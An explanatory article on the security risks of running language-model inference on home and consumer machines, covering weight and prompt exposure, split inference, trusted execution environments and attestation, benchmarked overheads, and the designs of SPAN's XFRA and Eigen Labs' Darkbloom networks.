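# Security risks of running AI models on untrusted home and consumer hardware

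## What changes when a model runs on machines its owner does not guard

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic with a very large set of learned numbers, called its weights. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. Most commercial inference happens in data centres, where one company controls the building, the staff and the network, but some projects now run it elsewhere. Volunteers lend graphics cards to shared networks over the internet, a network called Darkbloom sends requests to privately owned Macs, and the electrical-panel company SPAN has begun to place servers beside houses. The appeal is mostly spare capacity. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that idle graphics cards could make models much cheaper to serve. *XFRA White Paper* (Rao and Lander, 2026) makes a similar case on SPAN's behalf for household wiring, which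 it estimates is used at roughly 40% of its peak capacity on average.

Each machine in such a network is a node. The person with physical custody of a node is its host, who may or may not own it. A coordinator admits nodes to the network and sends them users' requests. The model owner, who holds the rights to the weights, is often separate from both the host and the coordinator and may never see the node. A malicious host might copy the weights, read what users write or change the answers. How easy each of these is depends first on what the node must hold to do its work.

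### One request through a model

When a user types a question, called the prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a long list of numbers for each token in a table that is part of the model's weights. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the processor multiplies the incoming numbers, X, by matrices of weights, W, to get XW. It also mixes information between tokens and applies some non-linear functions that take little compute. The numbers that pass between these steps are called activations. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

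A model answers a prompt in two phases. The processor first handles the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, called decoding. To avoid repeating computation, the machine keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the key-value cache. Data derived from the whole conversation therefore stays in a node's memory for as long as the session lasts.

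The security problem arises because an ordinary processor can multiply a model's inputs by its weights only if both are in readable form. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, states that inference requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but the white paper describes them as too immature for inference at this scale.

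### Three ways to lay out the model

The simplest layout puts a whole copy of the model on every node. The coordinator sends each request to one node, which does all the work, so the model has to be small enough to fit on a single machine. An XFRA node, SPAN's server for homes, has 16 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic). Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American, in *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*, that a modest-size language model could run on such a cluster. This layout exposes the most to an attacker, because one machine contains all the weights and the full text of every prompt and answer it handles.

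Larger models do not fit on one consumer machine. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, needs 352 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, while a gaming card may have 8. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) splits the model by layers across many servers. The user's computer stores the table of token vectors, looks up the vectors for the prompt and sends them to a server that holds the first few layers. Each server runs its layers, and the activations go to a server with the next ones. The final activations return to the user's computer, which chooses the next token. With 8-gigabyte cards, BLOOM would need 44 servers, or 22 if its weights were compressed to 8 bits. In a test on 14 servers across Europe and North America, the system ran at about 0.8 steps a second, which is slow but usable for some purposes.

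Splitting a model across hosts gives users' text limited protection, even though no single host has the whole model and hosts receive vectors instead of text. Borzunov and colleagues warn that hosts of the first layers can recover the tokens from these vectors, and they advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews Petals, the peer-to-peer framework exo and several related systems, and concludes that they optimise for speed and resource use, and that privacy is not a primary design goal.

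Designing for speed may even weaken secrecy. In Parallax, a later system of the same kind, Tong and colleagues found that sending activations between regions can take much longer than the computation at each stop, so their scheduler favors chains with as few stops as possible. With fewer stops, each machine holds a larger part of the model. Preventing any host from holding much of a secret model would therefore require longer chains, which would slow the answers.

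A vendor can also place its model on the customer's own device, so that the user and the host are the same person. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, explain that companies want to keep sensitive data on their premises, remote servers respond too slowly for cars and robots, and phones now have chips fast enough to run the models. Vendors already do this routinely. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome downloads a version of the company's Gemini Nano model suited to the device's hardware, for example one with 2 or 4 billion weights. Chen and Iyengar (2025), in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, mention reaching hundreds of millions of devices across those products.

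Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reports that desktop Chrome downloads a model's weights by default, in a file of several gigabytes called weights.bin. Someone had copied the file from a test version of the browser and posted it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as *Gemini Nano Extracted from Chrome Canary Version 128.0.6557.0*, with instructions for running it. They did not need to break in, because the file sat in a folder under the user's own account. Google presumably accepts the risk of copying for a small model, but shipping an expensive one this way would make less sense.

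When a provider runs a model on its own servers, users have no direct access to the weights, but the provider can read their prompts. *SpliTEE* (2026) describes keeping the weights secret and keeping the prompts secret as competing goals, and treats the weights as the easier of the two to protect in this setting. When the model runs on the customer's device, the prompts can stay there, but the weights become the harder part to protect. On a stranger's machine, both the weights and the prompts need protection from the machine's owner.

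### Who might attack, and what they could take

A host with physical custody of a machine does not always have administrative control of it. A Mac on Darkbloom belongs to its host, who has "full root access and physical custody of the hardware", according to Darkbloom's documentation. Root access is complete administrative control, which lets its holder install software, change settings and, unless something prevents it, inspect the memory of running programs. With XFRA, by contrast, SPAN installs the equipment at no cost and pays the homeowner a monthly rental, which implies that the company keeps ownership and control of the server. Such a host has no password to the machine but can physically reach it at any hour, because it sits in the side yard.

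The host is only one of the people a model owner or user might worry about:

- A visitor or thief has the same physical access for a shorter time, though a thief who carries the machine away can work on it at leisure.
- A remote intruder never comes near the house. Malware or a stolen password may give this person the administrator's powers, but not the ability to attach a probe to a memory chip.
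- A dishonest network operator may control the coordinator, the software on the nodes, or both. An honest host is then no protection, and users' requests may be readable before they reach any home.
- Colluding hosts pool what they have. This matters most when a network splits the model by layers, because several slices together may make up the whole.

Running a model on unguarded machines puts at risk the secrecy of the weights, the secrecy of prompts and outputs, and the correctness of the outputs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the confidentiality of the model and of user data as independent problems that need separate designs, and correctness is a third problem. The difference shows in the attackers that researchers study. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a device owner who follows the protocol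 but records everything that crosses the unprotected part of the machine. Saini and colleagues assume an owner who can also intercept and alter the traffic, which a defence against recording may do nothing to stop.

Borzunov and colleagues mention people who might tamper to influence others' results, and people who want the reward for serving a model without doing the calculation. Cutting costs may well be the more common motive. One way to do this is model substitution, in which a node serves a cheaper model than the user expected. Saini and colleagues suggest that a more ambitious attacker could alter a computation just enough to get past a security filter.

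If a model's weights are already public, there is no risk of theft, because anyone can download them. Petals served only openly available models, and Bankless' *Eigen Labs Is Turning Idle Macs into a Private AI Network* reports that Darkbloom's public test offered Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both of which have public weights. Users' prompts are still just as exposed, and a host can still return a false answer, although public weights make false answers easier to catch because anyone who has the inputs can repeat the calculation. A company that trains a public model further on private data does have new weights to protect, the case that Zhou and colleagues study.

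### What a large fleet does to small risks

A model's owner cannot undo the theft of its weights, and a thief needs only one copy. Each leaked prompt harms the person who wrote it. The two risks therefore grow very differently as a network gets larger.

Take a fleet of 8,000 nodes. At 12.5 kilowatts each they would draw about as much power as a medium-sized data centre of 100 megawatts, by the comparison in Scientific American. Suppose that every node holds a full copy of a secret model, and that each has a 0.1% chance of compromise over some period, independently of all the others. The probabilities are illustrative, with no measurement behind them, and independence is an assumption. The chance that at least one copy leaks is then

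1 − (1 − 0.001)^8000 = 1 − 0.999^8000 ≈ 99.97%.

The expected share of nodes that expose prompts is still only 0.1%, or eight machines. That may be tolerable for a user who sends one request. But if eight nodes are compromised and each request goes to a random node, a user who sends 1,000 requests has about a 63% chance of sending at least one to a compromised node.

If each node has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, a pilot of 100 homes, the size SPAN has planned for its first residential deployment, has a 9.5% chance of a leak. To reduce the risk of a leak to 1% across 8,000 nodes, each node's chance of compromise would have to fall to about one in 800,000.

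Real failures are unlikely to be independent. Nodes in a fleet tend to run the same software on the same hardware, so a flaw in one is probably present in all. In the extreme case, where either every node is compromised or none is, the chance of a leak drops to 0.1%, but a leak also exposes every user's prompts. The average share of exposed nodes stays the same, but the damage comes all at once instead of gradually. Attackers also choose their targets. Someone who wants the weights can sign up as a host, so 0.1% is a poor estimate of the risk from a deliberate attacker.

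Splitting the model lowers the estimated risk of theft, because a thief then needs every slice. If 8,000 nodes are spread evenly over 22 slices and the other assumptions stay the same, the chance that at least one copy of every slice leaks is around five in a trillion. That figure is not credible, because one person might enrol many nodes under different names. Petals also lets servers switch layers to balance the load. If a network did this with a secret model, a patient host could collect the slices one after another.

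### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption solves part of the problem. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, distinguishes three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use while a processor is working on it.

Encryption at rest protects a model file on a disk. A thief who unplugs and steals the machine cannot read the file unless the key is also on the disk. The protection covers only what the software encrypts. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of common programs for running models on consumer computers, found that some applications wrapped around the model saved prompts to disk as plain text. Encryption in transit protects a request on its way to the node, so someone who taps the home's internet connection sees only scrambled data.

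Encryption at rest and in transit does not protect the weights and the prompt during the calculation, because the machine has to decrypt them to use them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* identifies this period, when data is in clear text, as the remaining risk even in commercial clouds. In a private home, the person best placed to exploit that risk may be a resident. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes protection at rest and in transit as commonly deployed and protection in use as "the new frontier".

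The main hardware for keeping data encrypted during use is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. TEEs are used with attestation, which provides a signed statement of the hardware and software a machine is running. The signature traces back to a key the chip maker vouches for. Together, TEEs and attestation would let a model owner withhold the key to the weights until a remote machine has proved its hardware and software, even if whoever hosts the machine is the attacker.

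## How hardware isolation and attestation work, and what they cost

In a TEE, the processor hardware blocks access to the protected memory, even by the operating system's kernel, and turns off the debugging tools that could show what a program is doing.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) put this protection around a single program. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP put it around a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on a physical one. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested both of Intel's systems in *Confidential LLM Inference* and found TDX considerably easier to work with, because it can run complex AI software inside a standard version of Linux. But with TDX a model owner has to trust everything inside the virtual machine,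 including a full operating system, while SGX needs much less software.

### From power-on to a loaded model

Before anything runs on the node, the model owner encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key in a key management service, a server that releases keys only under set conditions. The encrypted file can then be stored on the host's disk, although the host could keep a copy in case the key later leaks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if only software rules protect the key service, whoever hosts it could use it to decrypt the weights, so in a home network the model owner would have to host it.

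The owner also needs a way to recognise the right software, so the developers compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The software is a generic loader that contains no secrets. It fetches, decrypts and runs a model, so the same loader can serve many models.

When the node starts the confidential virtual machine, it hashes each piece of software before running it, starting from a component that the hardware itself checks. This process is called measured boot. The usual scheme combines the hashes into one running value:

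new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A change to any component changes the final value, and software that loads later cannot erase the trace of what loaded earlier. Secure boot is a different safeguard, which refuses to run software without an approved signature. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use it to run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

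The key service then requests evidence from the node and sends it a new random number, called a nonce. Software in the virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, a public one for encrypting messages and a private one for decrypting them. It then requests a report from the processor that contains the measured values, the nonce and the public key. The processor signs the report with its attestation key. The nonce prevents a host from saving a report from an honest session and sending it again after changing the software. The public key ties the report to this virtual machine, since the private key exists only in its protected memory.

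To verify the report, the key service follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the chip maker. It also checks the nonce, the measured values and the hardware's settings against the expected values. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the GPU produces a separate report, signed with a key that the company fuses into the chip during manufacture. These checks detect, for example, a GPU in developer mode, which keeps encryption on but exposes performance counters from which an attacker might infer what the chip is doing.

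If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report and sends it back. The message passes through software that the host controls, but only the virtual machine can decrypt it. The virtual machine decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the weights inside protected memory, and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

Users' prompts need a similar procedure. The user's software checks an attestation report, then encrypts the prompt so that only the attested virtual machine can read it. Some services instead decrypt prompts when they reach the provider, then forward them to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this can still protect the weights, but the provider sees everything users write. If a home network worked this way, its coordinator would see everything users write.

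### What a valid report leaves open

A matching hash shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. The program has access to the weights and the prompts, so a hidden function or an ordinary bug could leak either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting every party inspect the source code. They prefer to check the finished program with a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the source and get exactly the same file.

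Old software is another weakness. If developers fix a hole in the loader, a host who kept the old version can still run it, obtain a genuine report and use the hole to reach the weights, unless the owner has removed the old hash from the approved list. Removing the hash would also cut off nodes that had not yet installed the update, and in a fleet of thousands of homes, some machines will be offline on the day it is released.

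An attestation report describes a machine only at the moment of signing, and NVIDIA recommends repeating attestation regularly. Attestation depends on keys staying secret, because anyone who extracts one can sign a report for an unprotected machine. It also doesn't prevent a host from cutting the machine's power.

### Joining a GPU to a confidential virtual machine

Most language models run mainly on a GPU, so protecting the CPU is not enough. The weights and activations have to move between the two chips, and the GPU has its own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for extending the protected area to the GPU.

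In the first, the GPU or other accelerator has its own TEE, with built-in isolation, encryption and attestation. If the key goes directly to the accelerator, the main processor only forwards encrypted data and needs no TEE. Alternatively, both chips can have TEEs, and the main processor decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the accelerator and sends it.

The second design attaches an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the main processor. Either the hardware lets only the TEE communicate with the accelerator, or the protected area is defined as the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator. Data crosses between the chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". The design looks especially weak for a home. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that devices for recording traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and a GPU, are quite common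 in the industry.

NVIDIA uses the version with two TEEs. The physical machine assigns a whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine's driver and the GPU's firmware then agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the key secret even if someone records every message. The GPU runs users' programs only after attestation succeeds.

The main processor still blocks the GPU from reading the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, which anyone on the machine can read. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it internally. The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag to each message so that the GPU or driver can detect any alteration. Both ends also count messages, so a recorded message fails the check if someone resends it. Newer processors and GPUs can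 instead encrypt the PCIe link, which avoids the extra copying, but both chips have to support it.

Running a model on several GPUs adds links between them that need protection. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, traffic between GPUs is unencrypted even in the protected multi-GPU mode. The later Blackwell generation can encrypt it. Sources disagree about whether the H100's own memory is encrypted. Biderman, Narayan and Ré say in *Mind the Trust Gap* that it is, while Chrapek and colleagues say that it is not and that memory encryption arrived with Blackwell. Chrapek and colleagues' account fits better with NVIDIA's description, in which the GPU decrypts data on its way into protected memory. The H100's memory is harder to tap than chips on a circuit board because it sits in the same package as the processor, but this is a weaker guarantee than encryption.

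For a machine in someone's side yard, the most important part of the documentation is the list of attacks that the design does not cover. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the system should stop "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on the PCIe or memory connections. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope but do not define the boundary between the two. In its 2026 guide to running confidential containers, NVIDIA considers most physical attacks out of scope and says that the machines should be in physically secure data centres. In the same guide, it promotes the technology as a way to put expensive proprietary weights on customers' premises without exposing them to the customers' administrators. These statements can both be true because an administrator with a password is a different attacker from someone with tools and an open case, but the host of a home node may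 be both.

### What consumer hardware offers

Confidential virtual machines are a feature of server processors. Intel provides TDX on Xeon, and AMD provides SEV-SNP on EPYC. Intel once included SGX in ordinary laptop and desktop chips but dropped it from the Core line starting with the 11th generation. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, which documents the company's May 2026 release, lists only Xeon and EPYC processors as hosts for its confidential GPUs. An ordinary gaming PC therefore lacks the processor support for confidential virtual machines, whatever graphics card it has.

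The second half, a supported GPU, is usually missing too. The GPUs on NVIDIA's list are the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. The list includes no GeForce gaming cards or workstation cards. An unlisted card may still have the necessary circuits, but a model owner could hardly rely on a configuration that NVIDIA has not validated. A GPU's generation is not a reliable guide to whether a machine supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper platforms support it, but a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* says that the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with a Blackwell GPU, does not.

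The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition is the exception, because it is a PCIe card that fits in a fairly conventional server. In release notes from August of that year, NVIDIA (2025) added support for it in one configuration, with a single GPU assigned to each confidential virtual machine and data passing through a bounce buffer. The card encrypts traffic to its external memory chips. According to the notes, it could not yet change its session keys during operation, so a node that ran for months would keep the same keys unless the operator restarted the virtual machine.

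The 2026 release still supports this card only in the single-GPU configuration. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives the example of a Dell server with eight of the cards and two EPYC processors. Every GPU in the machine must be in confidential mode, and NVIDIA requires a paid licence for production use.

Under these restrictions, a node with 16 such cards, the number of GPUs in SPAN's home server, would have to operate as 16 separate confidential machines, each running a model small enough for one card. Splitting a larger model among them would be slow. Chrapek and colleagues report that traffic between confidential H100 machines has to go through the main processors, which limits it to about 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 without the protection.

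Phones and many small computers have a different kind of TEE, Arm TrustZone. It divides the processor's work into an ordinary world, which runs the normal operating system and apps, and a secure world, which runs its own minimal operating system. A memory controller stops the ordinary world from reading up to eight protected regions of memory. Manufacturers usually reserve the secure world for small jobs such as handling keys, but *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can run a language model. TrustZone does not require memory encryption, however, so someone who reads the memory chips directly may find the weights unencrypted.

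The Secure Enclave is a small separate processor inside Apple's chips. It creates and stores keys and signs data with them, and a Mac's main operating system cannot read those keys. It does not run other developers' programs, so a language model on a Mac runs on the main processor and GPU, in ordinary memory. The Secure Enclave can contribute to evidence about the Mac's state, which Darkbloom uses, but it does not isolate the model.

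### Measured slowdowns

Researchers measure the overhead of a TEE by running the same model with the protection on and off. The table gives the main results. Batch size is the number of requests the machine processes together.

| Hardware | Model | Workload | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | Llama 2 | 1,024 tokens in, 128 out; batch of 1 or 6 | 4.8–6.2% | Chrapek and colleagues |
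| Intel TDX, one processor | Llama 2 | Same | 5.5–10.7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| NVIDIA H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Range of batch sizes and input lengths | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| NVIDIA H100 | 3 billion weights | 256 tokens in, 48 out; average over batches of 1 to 128 | 22% | Biderman and colleagues |
| NVIDIA H100 | 32 billion weights | Same | 0.3% | Biderman and colleagues |
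| NVIDIA HGX B300 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out; batches of 4 to 256 | 2.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA HGX B300 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out; batches of 4 to 256 | 1.0–3.6% | NVIDIA |
| TrustZone on an Orange Pi board | Four models, 1.1 to 8 billion weights | 128 tokens in, 64 out; one request at a time | 1.3–4.9% while decoding | Wang and colleagues |

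Most of the slowdowns are below 10%, which few users would notice. The main exception is the small model on the H100. The main processor has to encrypt every command that starts a piece of work on the GPU, and this takes roughly the same time however much work follows. A small model finishes each piece quickly, so encryption takes up a larger share of the total time. At batch sizes of 4 to 16, which Biderman and colleagues consider typical of chat services, the slowdown was about 28.5% for a model with 3 billion weights and 4.6% for one with 8 billion. This is unfortunate for home networks, whose machines are best suited to small models. Attestation added another 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat.

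The findings on large batches conflict. Chrapek and colleagues found that the H100's overhead shrank as batches grew, while Biderman and colleagues saw it rise significantly starting at a batch size of 32. In NVIDIA's test with shorter inputs, the overhead rose to 7.5% at a batch size of 128, then fell to 4.6% at 256. Differences in software probably explain some of this variation. NVIDIA describes several changes to the software that serves the model, including one that stops the scheduler from waiting while tokens are copied back from the GPU. The company advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is fair for its better results but overstates its worst.

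On CPUs, the overhead has different causes. Running in a virtual machine added 1.8–5.4% before any security features were on, and TDX added another 3.0–7.0%, much of it from encrypting memory traffic. Spreading the work over two processors raised the total overhead to 12–24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX, partly because the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needs two processors, and under TDX it exceeded the limit of 200 milliseconds per token that Chrapek and colleagues set based on human reading speed.

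Chrapek and colleagues calculated that, at cloud rental prices, a confidential H100 GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU for small batches of short requests. The difference disappeared at a batch size of 128. A lightly used node might therefore do without a confidential GPU, though it would still need a server CPU.

### A language model inside TrustZone

The TrustZone result in the table took much more engineering than the others. Protected memory has to be in one continuous block, and devices usually set it aside when they start. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, which is too much to reserve permanently on a phone. But if the system reserves the memory only when a user asks a question, it must first move other programs' data out of the way, then read the encrypted weights from storage and decrypt them. Wang and colleagues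 measured 11.6 seconds of this preparation in a simple version of the system. That version also had no access to the device's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for AI arithmetic, and needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

Their solution to the first problem relies on a model using its layers in a fixed order. The system can start computing with the first layers while it loads and decrypts later ones. It can also keep the first layers in protected memory between requests if there is room.

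The solution to the second problem splits the NPU's control software in two. Scheduling and power management stay in the ordinary world. A much smaller part, about 1,000 lines of code, runs in the secure world, where it starts the protected jobs and checks that the ordinary world has not repeated or reordered them. On three sets of realistic tasks, these changes cut the average wait for the first token by 76–91%.

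The remaining overhead depends on which unprotected system is used for comparison. The average wait for the first token was 5–28% longer than on one that also loads its weights from storage, and up to 55% longer with 128-token prompts. The overhead on short prompts was as much as 8.5-fold compared with a system that already had all its weights in memory. A home node that serves requests all day could keep the whole model in protected memory, so the 8.5-fold overhead would matter less there than on a phone.

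The design suits a vendor hiding a model from a phone's owner better than it suits someone running a model on a stranger's machine. Prompts reach the model through an app in the ordinary world, which is harmless when the user owns the device but would let a host read other people's questions. Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on memory and accept that software in the ordinary world can observe the sizes of the model's parts and how long jobs take. They argue that this may reveal the model's structure but not its weights.

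### Speed tests and security

None of these benchmarks involved an attack, and they would give the same percentages on a chip whose attestation key someone had already extracted. In the Stanford test, Biderman and colleagues wanted to keep prompts secret from the cloud provider, but the Azure machine they rented ran closed-source code in the virtual machine. They acknowledge that their demonstration therefore required trust in Azure, though this doesn't make their timings less valid. Chrapek and colleagues rate TEEs on main processors as more secure than the H100's, based on how mature the designs are and which memory and connections are encrypted, but they did not try to break into either.

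## What two home inference networks promise

SPAN's XFRA and Eigen Labs' Darkbloom both sell inference on computers at private homes. SPAN installs an enclosed server and runs it remotely. But Eigen Labs, a company known for software on the Ethereum blockchain, recruits people who already own Macs and tries to keep them from accessing one program on their own computers.

Most of the public information about the two networks comes from the companies behind them. Their documents are good evidence of how the companies designed the systems and which weaknesses they acknowledge, but proving that the protections work would take an independent audit or a serious attempt to break in.

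### A server in the side yard

When SPAN announced XFRA in April 2026, it named NVIDIA as a launch partner and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition as the first GPU. Each node has 16 GPUs, four CPUs and 3 terabytes of memory. Rao and Lander's diagram of the node shows the GPUs split between two liquid-cooled modules, along with a management gateway and a security camera.

This card supports confidential computing, so XFRA could in principle use it if the node's CPUs support it too. Rao and Lander never mention TEEs, confidential computing or attestation, though they may have left out technical detail because their readers included investors, utilities and homebuilders as well as computing companies. Still, a model owner has no basis for assuming that SPAN uses these protections.

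Rao and Lander cover security in two short paragraphs. SPAN's scheduling system encrypts communications, controls identities and access, and keeps customers' workloads separate. SPAN also monitors the fleet and keeps audit logs. For physical security, Rao and Lander list secure enclosures, monitoring and tamper-evident protections. If someone removes or compromises a node, SPAN can revoke its credentials and disable its access to workloads and sensitive data.

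These measures would probably defeat a casual thief but do less against a patient host. A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened the case but doesn't prevent it, and SPAN can respond only after it detects the opening. Revoking the node's credentials then stops it from receiving new work. This limits the loss of prompts but cannot recall weights that someone has already copied.

Rao and Lander don't mention encrypting the node's storage, although SPAN may well do so, since that is one way to make data on a stolen machine unreadable. They also don't mention protecting data in use, letting customers verify a node's software, or checking the node's answers. They don't explain how SPAN would detect a compromise, or which of its employees could read customers' data.

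Power cuts make tampering harder to detect. An XFRA node shuts down during a grid outage, when a utility asks for less demand, or when there is a safety problem, and the scheduler moves its work to other nodes. The home's electrical panel can also switch the node off when the internet connection is down. Because nodes normally disappear without warning, SPAN would need another signal, perhaps from the camera or the enclosure, to distinguish an outage from someone opening the case. When the node restarts, it presumably needs keys and credentials again. Rao and Lander do not explain how it proves that nobody altered it while it was off, which is an important question for a machine in this location.

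SPAN intends to sell capacity to large cloud companies, smaller GPU clouds and AI service providers, which would serve their own users. Those users might never learn that their requests ran on hardware in someone's side yard. Planned uses include retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A compromised node could then expose a business's internal files as well as users' questions. Rao and Lander do not name any models or restrict customers to public weights, so an XFRA node might hold secret weights.

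Their chapter on risks lists demand, technical performance, deployment, regulation and supply chains. It mentions security once, in a question about whether SPAN can deliver the performance, security, reliability and safety that customers expect from a distributed fleet. It does not list the theft of a node or of a customer's weights.

As of April 2026, SPAN had prototypes on its own premises that served paying customers, and it was extending its tests to a few homes. Rao and Lander planned to start the 100-home trial early in the third quarter with a company that builds houses to rent out. In such a house, the tenant, the landlord and the landlord's contractors may all have access to the node, and tenants change over time.

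It is unclear whether the trial has begun. Corbit (2026), in *Sunrun and SPAN Bring AI Compute Infrastructure to New Home Communities*, reported in September that SPAN and the home solar company Sunrun had expanded their partnership to put computing capacity in newly built communities. This plan for further deployment does not show that the first hundred nodes are running. SPAN aims to add more than 1 gigawatt of capacity a year starting in 2027, or about 80,000 nodes a year at 12.5 kilowatts each.

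According to *Sunrun ‘distributed data center’ pilot taps its home solar and battery network* (Martucci, 2026), Sunrun is expanding its own pilot, which will place computing hardware in homes that already have the company's solar panels and batteries.

### A request's path through Darkbloom

Darkbloom publishes much more about its security than SPAN does. In its documentation from November 2026, Darkbloom describes how a request travels between the user, the coordinator and a provider, its name for a Mac that runs models for the network:

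1. The user's software sends the request to the coordinator over TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Users can add a second layer by encrypting the request with a key that the coordinator publishes.
2. The coordinator decrypts the request in memory, checks it, reserves payment from the user's balance and chooses a Mac.
3. The coordinator encrypts the request again with that Mac's public key and forwards it. It never selects a Mac that has not registered a key.
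4. The Darkbloom program on the Mac decrypts the request and runs the model.
5. The Mac encrypts the answer in chunks and sends it to the coordinator, which returns it to the user. If a chunk arrives unencrypted or under the wrong key, the coordinator marks the Mac as untrusted and the request fails.

Apart from the user's own device, the text is therefore readable in the memory of both the coordinator and the Mac. The optional extra layer of encryption in the first step does not change this, because the coordinator holds the key. Darkbloom acknowledges that "this is not end-to-end encryption between you and the provider."

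Darkbloom had previously claimed otherwise. In its July documentation, it put the heading "End-to-end encryption" above an explanation that the coordinator re-encrypts each request for the chosen Mac. In September, it still told users on its home page that the coordinator "routes traffic it cannot read". The blog AI Beat (2026) had repeated the claim in April. These descriptions would have misled anyone who relied on them about who could read a prompt.

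The coordinator runs in a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud. This should prevent Google's hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, from reading the coordinator's memory. In July, Darkbloom specified AMD's SEV-SNP, but its November page lists only "AMD SEV". That could be shorthand for the same technology or the name of an older version with weaker protection.

Even the stronger version would not protect users from Eigen Labs, whose software handles the plaintext inside the virtual machine. Darkbloom promises that the coordinator writes no prompts or answers to its logs. The coordinator does record the user's account, the model, the number of tokens, the response time and the Mac that served the request. It also keeps keyed digests (fingerprints of the content made with a secret key) to help route requests to Macs that have useful data cached. On its privacy page,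 Darkbloom explains how users can look up a Mac's attestation status, but it offers no equivalent check of the coordinator's software.

### Locking an owner out of one program

Darkbloom runs the model in the Mac's ordinary memory, outside the Secure Enclave, so it relies on macOS to block the owner's access to that memory. When Darkbloom's program starts, it requests that macOS refuse debugging tools. Apple's Hardened Runtime stops other programs from reading the program's memory or inserting code. Darkbloom also turns off core dumps, which are copies of memory that a computer can save after a crash.

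An administrator could normally override such restrictions, but a macOS feature called System Integrity Protection (SIP) prevents this. The owner can disable SIP only by restarting the Mac, which ends the program. Darkbloom's technical paper includes a proof that SIP, once verified, cannot change while the program runs, according to commenters who quoted the paper on Hacker News, a technology discussion site.

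That argument rules out switching SIP off in the middle of a request, but not a macOS flaw that lets an owner get around SIP while it is on. Darkbloom cannot fix such flaws itself. The coordinator also has to verify that SIP was on at the start, which depends on evidence from a machine the owner controls.

In July, Darkbloom called physical probing of the memory chips "the only remaining attack" on a provider. But it conceded in the same documentation that another attack, forging the lower of its two grades of attestation, was difficult "though not impossible". The company's earlier launch post, EigenCloud's *Project Darkbloom*, was more careful, claiming protection against "common local inspection paths". In November, the company stated more clearly still that attestation and the other checks reduce the risk but "do not make the Mac owner cryptographically unable to read the process".

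Darkbloom also compared the remaining physical risk to the one Apple accepts for Private Cloud Compute, the system that answers some Siri and Apple Intelligence requests. Bankless likewise presents Darkbloom as a replica of that system. The physical risks differ, however, because Apple runs Private Cloud Compute in data centres, where it can control who reaches a server, while a Darkbloom host can take a Mac apart at home. Tapping the Mac's memory would still be hard because the chips are in the same package as the processor.

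The technical paper describes an additional safeguard, in which a hypervisor uses the processor's memory controls to isolate the program. The safeguard is optional, according to the passages on Hacker News. One commenter doubted that it could work while the model used the GPU. Darkbloom advertised it on its home page in September but does not list it among the protections on its November privacy page.

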